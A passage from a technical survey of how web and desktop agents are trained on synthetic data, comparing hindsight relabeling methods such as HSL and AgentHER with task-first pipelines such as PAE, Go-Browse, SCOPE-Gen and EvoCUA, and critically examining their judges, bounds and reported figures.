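How much this matters depends on the edit. Deleting the steps where the agent opened and closed a menu is harmless, because the page looks the same afterward. Deleting the search for "blue mug" makes the record jump from the home page to a results page, with "blue mug" in the search box and no action that put it there. In a run that did find a blue mug, an editor might drop the click on blue as redundant. The next page would still show blue selected, but the model would get no example of how to select it, and anyone who followed the edited steps in the real shop would end up with a white mug.

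Reordering can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the agent sorted the mugs by price and then filtered them by color. Each action is stored with the page on which it happened, so swapping the two puts the filter first, on a page that is already sorted, and then the sort, on a page with neither applied. SynthAgent reorders steps only when they appear independent. GPT-5.1 preferred the reordered version in 42 of 100 cases and the original in 27, but it was judging the records, which can read well even when the sequence of pages is impossible.

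Edits to the end of a run can do more damage. SynthAgent's prompt lets the model replace a give-up action with a completion action, and write the final answer, if it decides that success was within reach. After this cleanup, the judge counted 96.5% of training runs as complete, up from 73.8%, although the agents had taken no new actions. Part of that rise is legitimate, since some agents had probably found the answer and then carried on. But deleting steps can't add an action that the agent never took, and GPT-4.1 both made the edits and judged the results. In the run with the unresponsive sorting control, the task was to find the cheapest product by sorting. If the list never sorted, the nine-step version demonstrates a method that didn't work.

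SynWeaver's repair step has a sounder option, which is to shorten the instruction to match what the agent did. In its prompt's example, a ten-step run failed but had reached a product page after six steps. The model keeps those six steps and rewrites the task as "Navigate to the product page". This is ordinary hindsight relabeling, and the agent really took the steps that remain. The pipeline kept 99.52% of its pairs although only 74.79% of the tasks succeeded, so either about a quarter of the pairs were kept because of repairs, or some trajectories still don't match their instructions.

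Models also learn bad habits from unedited records. The detours in NNetNav's records really happened, but a model trained on them learns to take detours. In both sets of ablations, agents trained on edited records completed more WebArena tasks, and code checks most of those tasks. Editing therefore seems to remove more harm than it adds, at least on the few dozen tasks these agents can complete.

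WebArena's sites run on the researchers' own servers, so either team could have tested its edited runs directly by resetting the sites, replaying each run and discarding those that no longer reached the same final page. SynWeaver's crawler already replays recorded routes to return to earlier pages. Another option is to leave the useless steps in the history but not train the model to reproduce them. The record would stay accurate, and the model would see how the agent recovered from its mistakes.

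## Relabel the failed runs of agents that had a task: AgentHER and Hindsight Supervised Learning

The pipelines above start from exploration or from a task that a model guessed. Developers also have many runs in which an agent failed to carry out a proper instruction. Most training pipelines throw these runs away, but Hindsight Supervised Learning and AgentHER relabel them.

The argument for relabeling failed attempts is that they have a purpose, which random clicking lacks. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find a supplier below a price cap. It searches seven suppliers and picks one just above the cap. The comparison is complete and correct, so the run would be a good demonstration for the same instruction without the cap. The white-mug run is a failure of the same kind.

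*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that labeling a run is easier than carrying out a task, because the labeler can see how the environment responded and doesn't have to predict it. The paper's results fit this claim. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B completed 21% to 34% of the tasks as the agent in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. When it labeled another agent's runs in the same game, it was right in 180 of the 200 cases that the team checked by hand.

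### Hindsight Supervised Learning

Li and colleagues call their method Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL). It runs alongside ordinary fine-tuning on a benchmark's own demonstrations:

1. The agent, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, first trains on the demonstrations.
2. At each later training step, it attempts 18 instructions from the training set.
3. The labeler, Llama 3.3 70B, reads each run and lists every goal that the agent achieved at any point. It pairs each goal with the part of the run that led up to it. Runs that achieved nothing are left out.
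4. The labeler marks each action in the pair as relevant or irrelevant to the goal.
5. The new pairs join a queue of 100, and the oldest ones drop out.
6. The agent trains on a mixture, with a weight of 0.3 on the relabeled pairs and 0.7 on the original demonstrations.

Earlier hindsight methods mostly relabeled only failed runs, and only with the final outcome. HSL also searches successful runs for goals the agent achieved along the way. For example, a run that correctly buys the blue mug might also yield the instruction "Sort the blue mugs by price".

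If each run yields one pair, the queue replaces all its data about every six training steps, so the agent always trains on its recent runs. BAGEL and NNetNav instead build their datasets once, before the agent uses them.

### Masking and reweighting

Steps that don't serve the new goal are a problem here too. HSL keeps them in the history but doesn't train the agent to reproduce them, so it avoids the false records that SynthAgent and SynWeaver can create by deleting steps. With z equal to 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one, the loss on a relabeled run of T steps is

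$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\,z_t\,\log \pi(a_t \mid g',\, \text{history},\, o_t)$$

where g′ is the new goal. If the agent opened and closed a menu before finding the mug, the model still sees the menu in the record, but it gets no credit for opening it.

The other problem is that easy goals turn up most often. HSL therefore samples each pair with a weight that depends on n, the number of relevant actions:

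$$w=\Big(\frac{n}{T}\Big)^{0.8} n$$

A four-step run in which every action was relevant gets a weight of 4. A 24-step run with 12 relevant actions gets 6.9, and a 20-step run with four gets 1.1. Long tasks done efficiently therefore come up most often, while a one-action task such as "Open the shop's home page" weighs at most 1. This is a rough version of the difficulty correction in Eysenbach and colleagues' formula, with the number of relevant actions used as a proxy for how hard the goal is.

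Li and colleagues justify both devices with a bound on Δ, the average distance between the agent's action probabilities and an expert's, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$\Delta \;\le\; L_E + C_T\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}L_H} + C_T\,\delta_E, \qquad C_T = 2(T-1)$$

L_E and L_H measure how badly the agent fits the demonstrations and the relabeled runs. The factor κ grows when the relabeled runs rarely reach situations that an expert would face. Reweighting is meant to lower κ. The last term, δ_E, is the distance between the actions in the relabeled runs and the expert's actions. Masking is meant to lower δ_E. The bound is a reasonable guide to design, but it is very loose. ALFWorld runs have up to 40 steps, so C_T is 78, and the right side of the bound exceeds 1 once δ_E passes about 1.3%.

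### What HSL gained

Li and colleagues tested HSL on ALFWorld, on PlanCraft, where an agent crafts items in a simplified Minecraft interface, and on WebShop, a simulated online store. Each WebShop purchase is scored from 0 to 100 by how well the product matches the request. They also trained some of the agents with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred run was a demonstration, and the rejected run was one of the agent's own failures at the same task.

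| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 79.5% | 75.9% | 70.0% | 62.6 |
| Demonstrations and BAGEL's data | 88.1% | 87.1% | 69.2% | 63.5 |
| Demonstrations and HSL | 93.6% | 96.3% | 75.1% | 66.5 |
| Demonstrations, then DPO | 84.5% | 81.1% | 71.3% | 69.3 |
| Demonstrations and HSL, then DPO | 92.9% | 95.3% | 75.4% | 70.3 |

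The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs, and the PlanCraft figures come from a single run. HSL helped on all three benchmarks, by far the most on ALFWorld, where an agent wandering through a house can achieve several goals by accident. A WebShop run can achieve only one goal because it ends with one purchase. WebShop is the only one of the three that resembles a website, and HSL added four points to plain fine-tuning there and one point to DPO.

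The team also claims that HSL with less than a quarter of the demonstrations beats the same training without HSL on the full set. This holds on ALFWorld, where fine-tuning with HSL on 800 demonstrations reached 85.0% in familiar rooms and 83.6% in new ones, compared with 82.1% and 78.4% for fine-tuning without HSL on the full set of more than 3,200. It also holds there when both agents go through DPO. It doesn't hold on WebShop, where the DPO agent with HSL scored 65.5 on 1,000 demonstrations and the one without it scored 69.5 on the full set of more than 1,800. Li and colleagues also write that HSL nearly doubled the success rate in new rooms at 800 demonstrations, but their figures show a rise from 55.2% to 83.6%, an increase of about half.

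HSL needs fewer demonstrations but more computation. Relabeling took 62 seconds of each 98-second training step, more than collecting the runs and updating the model combined.

Without masking, the agent trained on 800 demonstrations scored 62.9% in familiar rooms, the same as with no relabeled data. A weak agent often goes back and forth, and copying those moves apparently cancelled out whatever the new goals taught it. Masking mattered less for agents that started with more demonstrations.

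Relabeling only failed runs, with only their final outcome, did much worse than the full method. This restricted version beat plain fine-tuning with 800 demonstrations (79.3% against 62.9%) but did worse than plain fine-tuning with the full set (75.7% against 82.1%). Li and colleagues point out that a better agent produces fewer failures to relabel. The result is a concern for anyone who plans to improve a strong agent from its failures alone, although the experiment covers one small model in one text game.

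The labeler's task was also easier than it would be on the open web. Its ALFWorld prompt lists six kinds of goal, such as putting a clean object somewhere, and the labeler only has to fill in the blanks. In PlanCraft, the environment reports which item the agent crafted, so the labeler only works out the recipe. Even with the list of goals, the labeler sometimes credited the agent with a task it had only partly done. In one case the agent cooled a tomato with the fridge but never put it inside, and the labeler wrote "put a cool tomato in fridge".

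The relabeled data was also skewed toward what the agent tends to do, and reweighting can't add goals that never occur. "Examine an object under a lamp" made up less than 5% of the relabeled goals, because agents rarely do this by accident, and the agent trained on 800 demonstrations succeeded at only about 55% of such tasks.

### How AgentHER relabels a failure

AgentHER needs neither a list of goals nor new runs. It takes a finished set of failures and processes each one in four stages:

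1. A failure detector assigns one of six types: incomplete, constraint violated, wrong result, tool error, hallucination or off topic. It also decides whether the run contains anything worth recovering and gives it a weight between 0 and 1. Runs with a weight below 0.3, such as those in which the agent invented what a page showed, go no further.
2. An outcome extractor, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, lists what the agent achieved and the facts it observed.
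3. GPT-4o-mini then acts as the labeler. It reads this list, with the original instruction as a guide to style, and writes a new instruction along with its confidence that the run satisfies it. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, reads the instruction and the run and gives its own confidence. Both must reach 0.5, and the labeler gets up to three attempts.
4. A program converts the accepted pairs into training data.

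Ding worries that one model used twice would repeat its own mistakes, so the second judge comes from a different company and was trained on different data. For the tests, Ding chose GPT-3.5 Turbo because it fails in varied ways, and it produced 3,000 failed runs on WebArena. AgentHER turned 2,144 of them into new pairs for $2.98 in about 26 minutes. Incomplete runs and violated constraints made up 63% of the failures and were the most useful to relabel. Tool errors helped least, since a crash leaves little to describe.

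AgentHER trains on the pairs by supervised fine-tuning and then by preference training. The preference step is unusual. DPO normally compares two responses to the same instruction, but AgentHER compares the same trajectory under two instructions. With τ for the trajectory, ĝ for the new goal, g for the original one and w for the weight from the first stage, the loss for each pair is

$$-\,w\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid\hat g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid\hat g)}-\log\frac{\pi(\tau\mid g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid g)}\right]\right)$$

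Here π_ref is the model before training, β is a constant set to 0.1, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the white-mug run more likely after "Put a white mug in the cart" and less likely after "Put the cheapest blue mug in the cart". Each relabeled success therefore has a matching negative example, which also matters for learning a reward.

The contrast has drawbacks for training an agent. Most of the white-mug run was right for both instructions, but the loss makes the whole run, including the search and the sorting, less likely under the original one. The run also contains no example of clicking on blue. Even so, dropping the preference step lowered Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 26.5% to 24.0%, or about five tasks out of 200.

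### Testing the gains

Ding collected training runs on 612 WebArena tasks and tested the agents on the other 200. Ding also reports scores on all 812 tasks, as is usual for WebArena. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | 200 held-out tasks | All 812 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 8.6% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% | no figure |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 18.9% |
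| AgentHER with random instructions | 20.4% | no figure |
| Full AgentHER | 26.5% | 27.8% |

AgentHER's gain over using only successful runs was 8.7 points on the held-out tasks, and between 7.6 and 8.4 points for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B. AgentHER also beat Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts reusable procedures from successful runs, by about four points.

The middle rows suggest that correct relabeling explains only part of the gain. Failures under their original instructions are by definition mislabeled, yet training on them raised the success rate from 8.2% to 13.9%. Ding writes that relabeling with random instructions "harms performance", but that is only in comparison with the full method, and agents trained that way still did better than agents trained on successes alone. Part of what an agent learns from these runs must therefore be unrelated to the goal, such as how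 to write valid commands or use a search box. Agents trained on OS-Genesis's failed runs benefited similarly. About 2.6 points of AgentHER's 8.7-point gain came without meaningful instructions, so the other 6.1 points are a better estimate of what correct relabeling adds.

The 200 held-out tasks also use the same websites as the training runs, such as the WebArena shop. Ding balanced the split by site category, not by WebArena's task templates, so many test tasks probably have a near-copy among the training tasks. The gain is therefore evidence that relabeling can improve an agent on sites where developers already have its failed runs.

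Ding tested whether training on AgentHER's WebArena data also helps on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call outside software services. Qwen2.5-7B completed 44.6% of ToolBench tasks before further training, 61.2% after training on successful ToolBench runs, and 66.6% after training on the WebArena data. Ding takes this as a sign of general planning ability. It seems at least as likely that the model was initially bad at the format of agent tasks and that almost any multi-step data would have fixed that.

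Several of the differences are too small to mean much. Each task in the 200-task test is worth half a point, so the 0.8 points that Ding credits to the second judge amount to one or two tasks. Averaging over three training runs doesn't help, because all three are tested on the same 200 tasks.

Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. The untrained model is deterministic, so its score on 200 tasks should be a multiple of 0.5%, but the reported score is 8.2%. According to Ding's analysis of runs stuck in loops, the failure detector passed about 2,240 of the 3,000 runs, but the single-judge version of AgentHER reportedly accepted 78% of the 3,000, or 2,340. Neither discrepancy overturns the main result, but both are reasons to wait for a replication before relying on the exact figures.

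### Testing the label controls

Three graduate students checked a sample of relabeled WebArena pairs without seeing the original instructions. They found 159 of 169 pairs valid when the pairs were filtered only by the labeler's confidence, and 133 of 137 when the second judge also had to agree. With only four errors in the second group, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 7%. If the 137 pairs are a subset of the 169, as the sampling suggests, the second judge removed six bad pairs and 26 good ones. Losing those good pairs is acceptable when each costs a fraction of a cent.

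The printed algorithm lets some pairs bypass this control. The second judge reads a pair only if the labeler's confidence is at least 0.5, and if the judge rejects it, the algorithm tries again. Below 0.5, the algorithm skips the judge and stores the pair as a fallback, which it accepts after the last attempt if the confidence is at least 0.4.

Suppose the labeler first writes "Put a blue mug in the cart" with a confidence of 0.9, and the second judge rejects it because the mug is white. The labeler's next two attempts each get a confidence of 0.45. AgentHER then accepts one of these without sending it to the second judge. The labeler gets only a summary of the run, so nothing has checked the accepted instruction against the full record. This violates Ding's definition of a valid goal, which requires approval from both judges. The algorithm could fix this by sending every fallback to the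 second judge before accepting it.

Both judges can also miss a plain mistake. In one of Ding's two worked examples, the agent had to list which of the user's open issues in a GitLab project had not been updated for 30 days. The site returned 11 open issues. The agent filtered for recent updates, got eight, and answered that there were eight open issues, all recent. The other three were stale, so the answer was wrong, but the failure detector recorded that no issue met the 30-day condition.

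AgentHER's new instruction was to list all open issues assigned to the user, with their labels and dates. The labeler gave it a confidence of 0.86 and the second judge 0.91, on the grounds that the site had returned 11 issues with those details. But the agent's answer mentioned only eight issues, so a benchmark that checks answers would probably fail the run on the new instruction too. AgentHER leaves trajectories unchanged, so the wrong answer goes into the training data as part of a run labeled successful.

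Ding argues that a few such errors do little damage. If a fraction p of the accepted pairs is valid, the expected gain over training on successes alone is at least

$$p\,\Delta_{\text{perfect}}-(1-p)\,\varepsilon$$

where Δ_perfect is the gain that a perfect judge would bring. Ding describes ε as a limit on the harm from a single bad pair. With p at 0.971, the gain stays positive as long as ε is no more than 33 times Δ_perfect, which sounds like an enormous safety margin.

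The units don't match, however. Δ_perfect is the gain from the whole dataset, and the derivation divides both quantities by the number of pairs, so for the formula to work, ε has to be the loss if every pair were bad. With the measured 8.7 points for Δ_perfect, the condition requires this loss to be below about 290 points. An agent that starts at 17.8% can't lose more than 17.8 points, so the condition always holds and gives no information about label errors.

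If ε is the harm from one bad pair, the formula has to include the number of pairs. At an error rate of 2.9%, about 62 of the 2,144 pairs are bad. The gain of about 8.4 points outweighs their harm only if each one lowers the agent's score by less than about 0.14 points on average. Random errors may well meet that condition. The argument also assumes that errors are independent, but two judges that both accept answers like the one about the eight issues will make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

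### Rewriting failures for an agent's memory

Failed runs can also help an agent without further training. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method for agents that handle a stream of tasks in the same environment. After each run, the language model lists goals it could now work out how to achieve and writes a short plain-English plan for each. ECHO stores the plans in the agent's memory. If the memory already has a plan for a goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one.

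The goals in this list can include things the agent didn't do. In one run, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way, and ECHO wrote a three-step plan for picking up the star. In the mug shop, if an agent failed to find a blue mug but saw a teapot on the results page, ECHO could store a plan for buying the teapot. Like a task from OS-Genesis, the plan is a guess based on real observations, so it may not work. Hu and colleagues gave 40 of these plans back to the agent, which reached the goal in 34 cases. Four of the six failures happened because the agent departed from the plan, and two because the plan contained an impossible step.

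ECHO was tested with GPT-4o in ten small grid worlds, each containing four objects. The agent received 16 requests in a row, each to pick up a randomly chosen object, and started from the same position each time. Its average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent with no memory, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. An otherwise similar method that stored plans only from successful runs improved little when it adopted ECHO's rule about shorter plans, so most of ECHO's advantage came from its use of failures.

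ECHO did less well on a second test, in which the agent answered 248 questions by contacting simulated colleagues in five organizations. With ECHO, the agent needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent with no memory, but the most accurate method was Reflexion, which only has the agent write notes on what went wrong. ECHO may have helped less here because a plan for one question can be of little use for the next, whereas remembering where an object is helps with every later request for it.

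Ding also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on ECHO's rewritten runs. The model reached 21.6% on the held-out WebArena tasks, compared with 26.5% for AgentHER. Ding suggests that rewriting can amplify errors in reasoning. That is plausible, but Hu and colleagues designed ECHO's plans for an agent to read, not for a model to imitate.

*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) combines the two ideas in a knowledge base that an agent consults. It gives a failed run a new task that the run would have passed, then has the agent carry out that task from scratch. BREW writes notes on what went wrong from the original failure and on what to do from the relabeled version. Relabeling raised the share of passing runs behind the notes from half to about two thirds and improved success rates on every benchmark tested, including OSWorld. BREW keeps the remaining third as failures so that the agent doesn't become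 overconfident.

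## Set the task first and check the result: the case against relabeling

A labeler can nearly always find an instruction that a run seems to satisfy, as AgentHER's labeler did for the agent that miscounted its open issues. Some researchers prevent this by setting the task before the run. Their judge can still make mistakes, but the goal doesn't change to fit what the agent did.

A fixed goal also makes failures informative. Suppose 20 runs try to buy a blue mug and 12 end with a white one. Comparing the good and bad attempts at the same task shows that the click on blue made the difference. Relabeling instead turns the 12 bad runs into good examples of buying a white mug. A developer who knows the task in advance can also write a check for it and test that check on right and wrong results before any agent starts.

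The usual objection to writing the instruction first is that models propose impossible tasks. Developers have responded by discarding tasks that no agent completes, letting the model explore before it proposes tasks, or generating the files and starting state along with the task.

### A proposer, an agent and a judge

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that vision-language models are better at proposing and checking tasks than at doing them. For example, a model can easily think of things that people do in an online shop, and it can see from a screenshot whether the right product is in the cart, but it is much worse at getting the product there. So even a weak model might be able to set and grade tasks for an agent.

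For well-known sites such as Amazon, PAE's proposer receives only the website's name. The agent, a version of the open model LLaVA-1.6 already fine-tuned on runs by Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has at most ten steps per task. The judge receives the last three screenshots and the agent's answer, and returns 1 or 0. The agent then trains to reproduce its successful runs, and the cycle repeats. An impossible task wastes some steps but adds no training data, as long as the judge scores the run 0.

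This raised the seven-billion-parameter agent from 14.9% to 22.3% on WebVoyager, and from 18.0% to 24.6% on an easier, code-checked set of 208 WebArena tasks. On 500 generated tasks from 85 sites that PAE had not used in training, the score rose from 9.1% to 16.3%. The results also supported the claim about weak judges. Qwen2-VL-7B completed only 7.5% of the WebArena set as an agent, but the LLaVA agent still reached 23.1% with Qwen2-VL-7B as both proposer and judge.

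Human annotators disagreed with the main judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, on 8.6% of runs. The error rate among accepted runs can be much higher when few runs succeed. If an agent completes 22% of its tasks and the judge's errors are split evenly between false successes and false failures, 4.3% of all runs are false successes, or about a fifth of the runs the judge accepts.

Zhou and colleagues tried two other kinds of judge, and both did worse. One scored each step separately, but so generously that the agent ended up below its starting level. The other was code that Claude 3 Sonnet wrote for the proposed tasks after being given three of WebArena's checking functions. The model often made up the success criterion, for example by requiring a page address that didn't exist, so most tasks became impossible to learn. Writing a check in advance is therefore a safeguard only if somebody tests the check.

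### Exploring before setting the task

NNetNav and OS-Genesis both beat instruction-first data in their own comparisons, but those baselines proposed tasks from a first screen. A proposer that explores the site is a stronger opponent. Gandhi and Neubig (2025), in *Go-Browse*, keep a queue of discovered pages and process them one by one:

1. An agent starts on a page from the queue, clicks around, and proposes tasks that lead to neighboring pages. Two more agents propose tasks to do on the page itself.
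2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempts each task up to three times, and a GPT-4o judge grades the runs. Go-Browse discards tasks that never succeed.
3. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, attempt the remaining tasks, sometimes from the page itself and sometimes from the site's home page.
4. New pages that the runs reach join the queue.

An agent that starts on the page itself doesn't have to find it first, so even weak models succeed fairly often on tasks deep inside a site. Returning to known pages also makes the data cover more pages. With 30 proposed tasks per site, agents visited 183 distinct pages when all the tasks came from one page and 260 when they came from 15.

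Go-Browse collected 9,504 successful runs on WebArena's five sites for about $976, or roughly ten cents each. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on them raised its success rate on all 812 WebArena tasks from 8.3% to 21.7%. The same base model reached 18.8% when Gandhi and Neubig trained it on NNetNav's WebArena data. Two equally good agents with independent results would differ by at least this gap of about 24 tasks roughly one time in seven. Go-Browse also used a model newer than NNetNav, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to produce a third of its successful runs.

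The results for single sites fit the argument about coverage. The Go-Browse agent did much better than the NNetNav agent on the shop's admin panel (25.3% against 14.3%), where useful pages are hard to find. It did worse on GitLab (15.3% against 19.9%), which makes up a large share of NNetNav's data. Neither dataset helped much elsewhere. On Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks, the Go-Browse agent completed 16 and the NNetNav agent 12.

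Go-Browse's feasibility check wrongly discards tasks that are possible but too hard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The check discarded 403 tasks, and the finished dataset has 3,422. Gandhi and Neubig also left 17,245 failed runs unused, although being able to use failures is supposed to be an advantage of fixed tasks.

*Self-Guided Hierarchical Exploration for Generalist Foundation Model Web Agents* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes SAGE, in which an agent maps each site before training begins. A task generator reads the map and later adjusts the tasks to the agent's record. For example, if the agent keeps failing to find an apple pie recipe that takes under 30 minutes and has more than four stars and at least 50 likes, the generator drops the star requirement. The agent then has to attempt the easier task. AgentHER also drops conditions from failed tasks, but it attaches the easier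 instruction to the old run.

SAGE explores several continuations from the same page, so it often has a successful and a failed run that share their first steps. It finds the step where they diverge and trains the agent to prefer the successful continuation from there. In the mug shop, both runs would reach the product page with white selected. The agent would then click blue in one run and "Add to cart" in the other, and SAGE would train it on that choice.

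| Model | WebVoyager: untrained | PAE | SAGE | WebArena selection: untrained | PAE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.9% | 25.0% | 30.1% | 9.4% | 22.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 11.3% | 40.8% | 47.5% | 15.6% | 31.5% | 39.7% |

These scores are not comparable with Go-Browse's because the WebArena selection combines two reduced task sets. The larger model reached 35.5% when it trained on a fixed set of tasks, without the adjustments. It reached 36.9% without the search and the paired runs, so learning from failures accounts for at most three of the eight points by which SAGE beats PAE.

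SAGE also trains its judge instead of only prompting one. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B agreed with human verdicts on 90% of runs, compared with 75% before training and 82% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included some human-labeled runs, which a pipeline without annotators wouldn't have.

### Testing the check with near misses

PAE's generated checks failed because nothing tested them. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, test theirs. Their pipeline, SCOPE-Gen, makes desktop tasks in four stages, with a different language model for each:

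1. The first model combines one to three basic abilities of an application into an instruction, and lists the file names, values and conditions for success.
2. The second writes a program that creates the starting files and state, without doing any of the requested work.
3. The third reads the list and the files, and writes a program, the evaluator, that scores the final state between 0 and 1.
4. The fourth makes one correct result and several near misses, which resemble an agent's likely mistakes. It changes a value, leaves out an operation or does only part of the work.

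Ordinary code then runs the evaluator e on all of these states. With s₀ for the starting state, s⁺ for the correct result and each s⁻ for a near miss, a task passes only if

$$e(s_0)=0,\qquad e(s^+)=1,\qquad e(s^-_k)<1\ \text{ for every } k$$

If any condition fails, the third model gets the logs and rewrites the evaluator, and the fourth makes new results to test it on. SCOPE-Gen drops the task after two unsuccessful repairs.

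One task asks the agent to open an employee timesheet, enter the formula =B5\*C5\*24 in cell D5, show the result to two decimal places and save the file. The evaluator gave 0 to the untouched sheet, 1 to the correct one, and 0.5 to each of two sheets that met only one of the two requirements. In another test, the score should stay at 1 after two unrelated cells in the correct sheet are changed.

In the mug shop, a near miss would be a cart containing a white mug. An evaluator that only counts the items in the cart would give it a full score, and the test would expose the error. A labeler's instruction gets no comparable test, because the labeler sees one run and describes it.

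The test can miss some errors. The evaluator and the near misses both come from the first model's list of conditions, so if that list leaves out the color, the evaluator won't check it and no near miss will have the wrong color. Using different models doesn't help when they all read the same faulty list. The test is also better at catching lenient evaluators than overly strict ones, because it includes only one correct result. An evaluator that compares the text of the formula would reject =C5\*B5\*24, which gives the same number, and the three conditions would not reveal that mistake.

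Kang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus on 4,344 generated tasks and kept 2,199 successful runs. The rest include real failures and runs that broke formatting rules, and may include correct work that a strict evaluator rejected, but the published numbers don't separate them. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the successful runs and some safety examples, then used 961 more tasks for reinforcement learning, with the evaluator's score as the reward. On OSWorld's 361 tasks, the success rate rose from 41.80% to 49.72% after fine-tuning and to 54.17% after reinforcement learning. The total gain of about 45 tasks is too large to be luck. The 16 tasks gained from reinforcement learning could be luck, since two equally good agents would differ by that much nearly one time in four.

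Even a perfect check of the final state can't detect what happened on the way. An agent might type a password into a fake login page, notice the mistake, move to the real site and finish the task, leaving the machine in the same state as a safe run would. For tasks with a planted hazard, Kang and colleagues therefore run a second program after every action and mark the whole run as unsafe if the agent triggers a hazard even once. Training on ordinary tasks alone raised the share of attacks avoided on the safety benchmark OS-BLIND only from 5.0% to 6.7%.

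### EvoCUA's validators and its reasoning

*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, also checks the final state with generated code. A vision-language model writes the instruction, a reference result and the validator together, and runs the code in a virtual machine until it works. The team tests validators against real attempts instead of invented near misses. A reference agent carries out the tasks, a separate reward model also grades the runs, and people inspect cases where the validator's pass rate differs sharply from the reward model's. This can catch both lenient and strict validators, but it needs human time and misses errors that the validator and the reward model share.

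EvoCUA still writes reasoning in hindsight for its starting set of about 1,000 trajectories. A model reads the finished actions and makes up reasoning that explains them, much as in NNetNav. The reasoning may be fictional, but the demonstration isn't mislabeled, because the goal and the actions don't change.

Xue and colleagues find failed runs too noisy to train on directly, so they look for the first step where a failed run takes a different action from a successful one although their screens still match. They use direct preference optimization to favor the better action at that step. A second set of pairs starts just after the mistake and favors noticing the problem over carrying on. Preference training added 3.2 points on OSWorld, about as much as the 3.1 points from fine-tuning on successful runs. Overall, their method, EvoCUA, raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score from 41.0% to 56.7%.

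If a task turns out to be impossible, EvoCUA keeps only the final reasoning and the action that reports failure. Relabeling would probably give such a run an achievable goal, and the agent would lose an example of how to tell a user that a task can't be done.

### People's demonstrations and recorded work

Human demonstrations extend the argument for fixed tasks, because a person can supply both a realistic goal and a competent run. Experiments with Explorer and OS-Genesis suggest that human runs also make better training data than synthetic ones.

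Human demonstrations are hard to collect in large numbers. At five minutes each, recording the 30,000 in MolmoWeb's training data would take 2,500 hours. Recorded workflows, in which software logs people doing their ordinary jobs, could be cheaper, and *ScribeAgent* (2024) trained web agents on such data. But these logs don't always include the goal, and then a labeler has to write it afterward, which is hindsight relabeling again.

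EvoCUA gives a rough idea of how much generated tasks add to human data. OpenCUA-72B, an open agent that Xue and colleagues describe as relying heavily on demonstrations, scored 45.0% on OSWorld, and further training with EvoCUA's method raised its score by 10.7 points. In PAE, giving the task proposer ten screenshots per site from human demonstrations raised the agent's score only from 24.6% to 25.7%. Human demonstrations seem to be more useful as examples to copy than as hints about which tasks to set.

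### Where a check can run

The main objection to this case is that the best checks need software that a developer can reset, and the same objection applies to the replay checks in HATS and Davinci-Tool. SCOPE-Gen has to create the starting state and read the final one. EvoCUA uses Meituan's own infrastructure, which can run more than 100,000 virtual machines at once, and its experiments used over a million accelerator hours. Li and colleagues point out in a survey that real environments can't be reproduced, and that hand-built simulations are expensive and cover few scenarios. SCOPE-Gen lowers the cost of building, but its set-up programs may not use the network, so its tasks are limited to what a script can create on one machine.

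Live sites also change while researchers are using them. Zhou and colleagues dropped Google Flights and Booking from WebVoyager because updates had made the tasks impossible. Even WebArena's self-hosted GitLab and admin panel were unusable for PAE's training, because they didn't support collecting many runs in parallel.

PAE and SAGE set their tasks first and still trained on live sites, but they had to go back to a model that checks the result from screenshots. Screenshots are often enough to check a cart, which the shop displays in full. They are much less reliable for a changed account setting or a sent message, where the last three screens may show only a confirmation. A developer working on live sites therefore gets the fixed goal and the informative failures, but not the tested check.

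## Do relabeled goals match what users ask for?

Relabeling takes its goals from whatever an agent happened to do, which may not be what people want done. If the mug shop's customers mostly want to track parcels and return chipped mugs, an agent trained on thousands of product searches has practiced the wrong skills, even if every label is correct. When developers set the task before the run instead, a model still has to predict which tasks people want, and its predictions can also be wrong.

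Synthetic instructions can differ from users' requests in four ways:

- **Task mix.** Some tasks may be much more common in the data than among users, and others may be missing, as returns would be here.
- **Wording.** A user types "cheapest blue mug pls". A labeler might write "Search for 'blue mug', sort the results by price and add the first product to the cart."
- **Missing details.** A user who asks for a blue mug may not say what size or how many, so the agent has to choose something sensible or ask.
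- **Unstated conditions.** The same user would be annoyed to pay $30 for delivery, or to find that the agent had signed them up for a newsletter, but wouldn't think to mention either.

When a request leaves out a detail, several results are acceptable, but when it leaves out a condition the user has in mind, a result can follow the instruction and still be wrong. Usage statistics can show how common each kind of task is, but studying how people word their requests requires the text of real ones, and only the person who made a request knows its unstated conditions.

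### Where BAGEL's demonstrations missed the test

Benchmark instructions are only a stand-in for users' requests because researchers write them, but mismatches between these instructions and relabeled goals are easy to see. BAGEL's error analysis found three mismatches.

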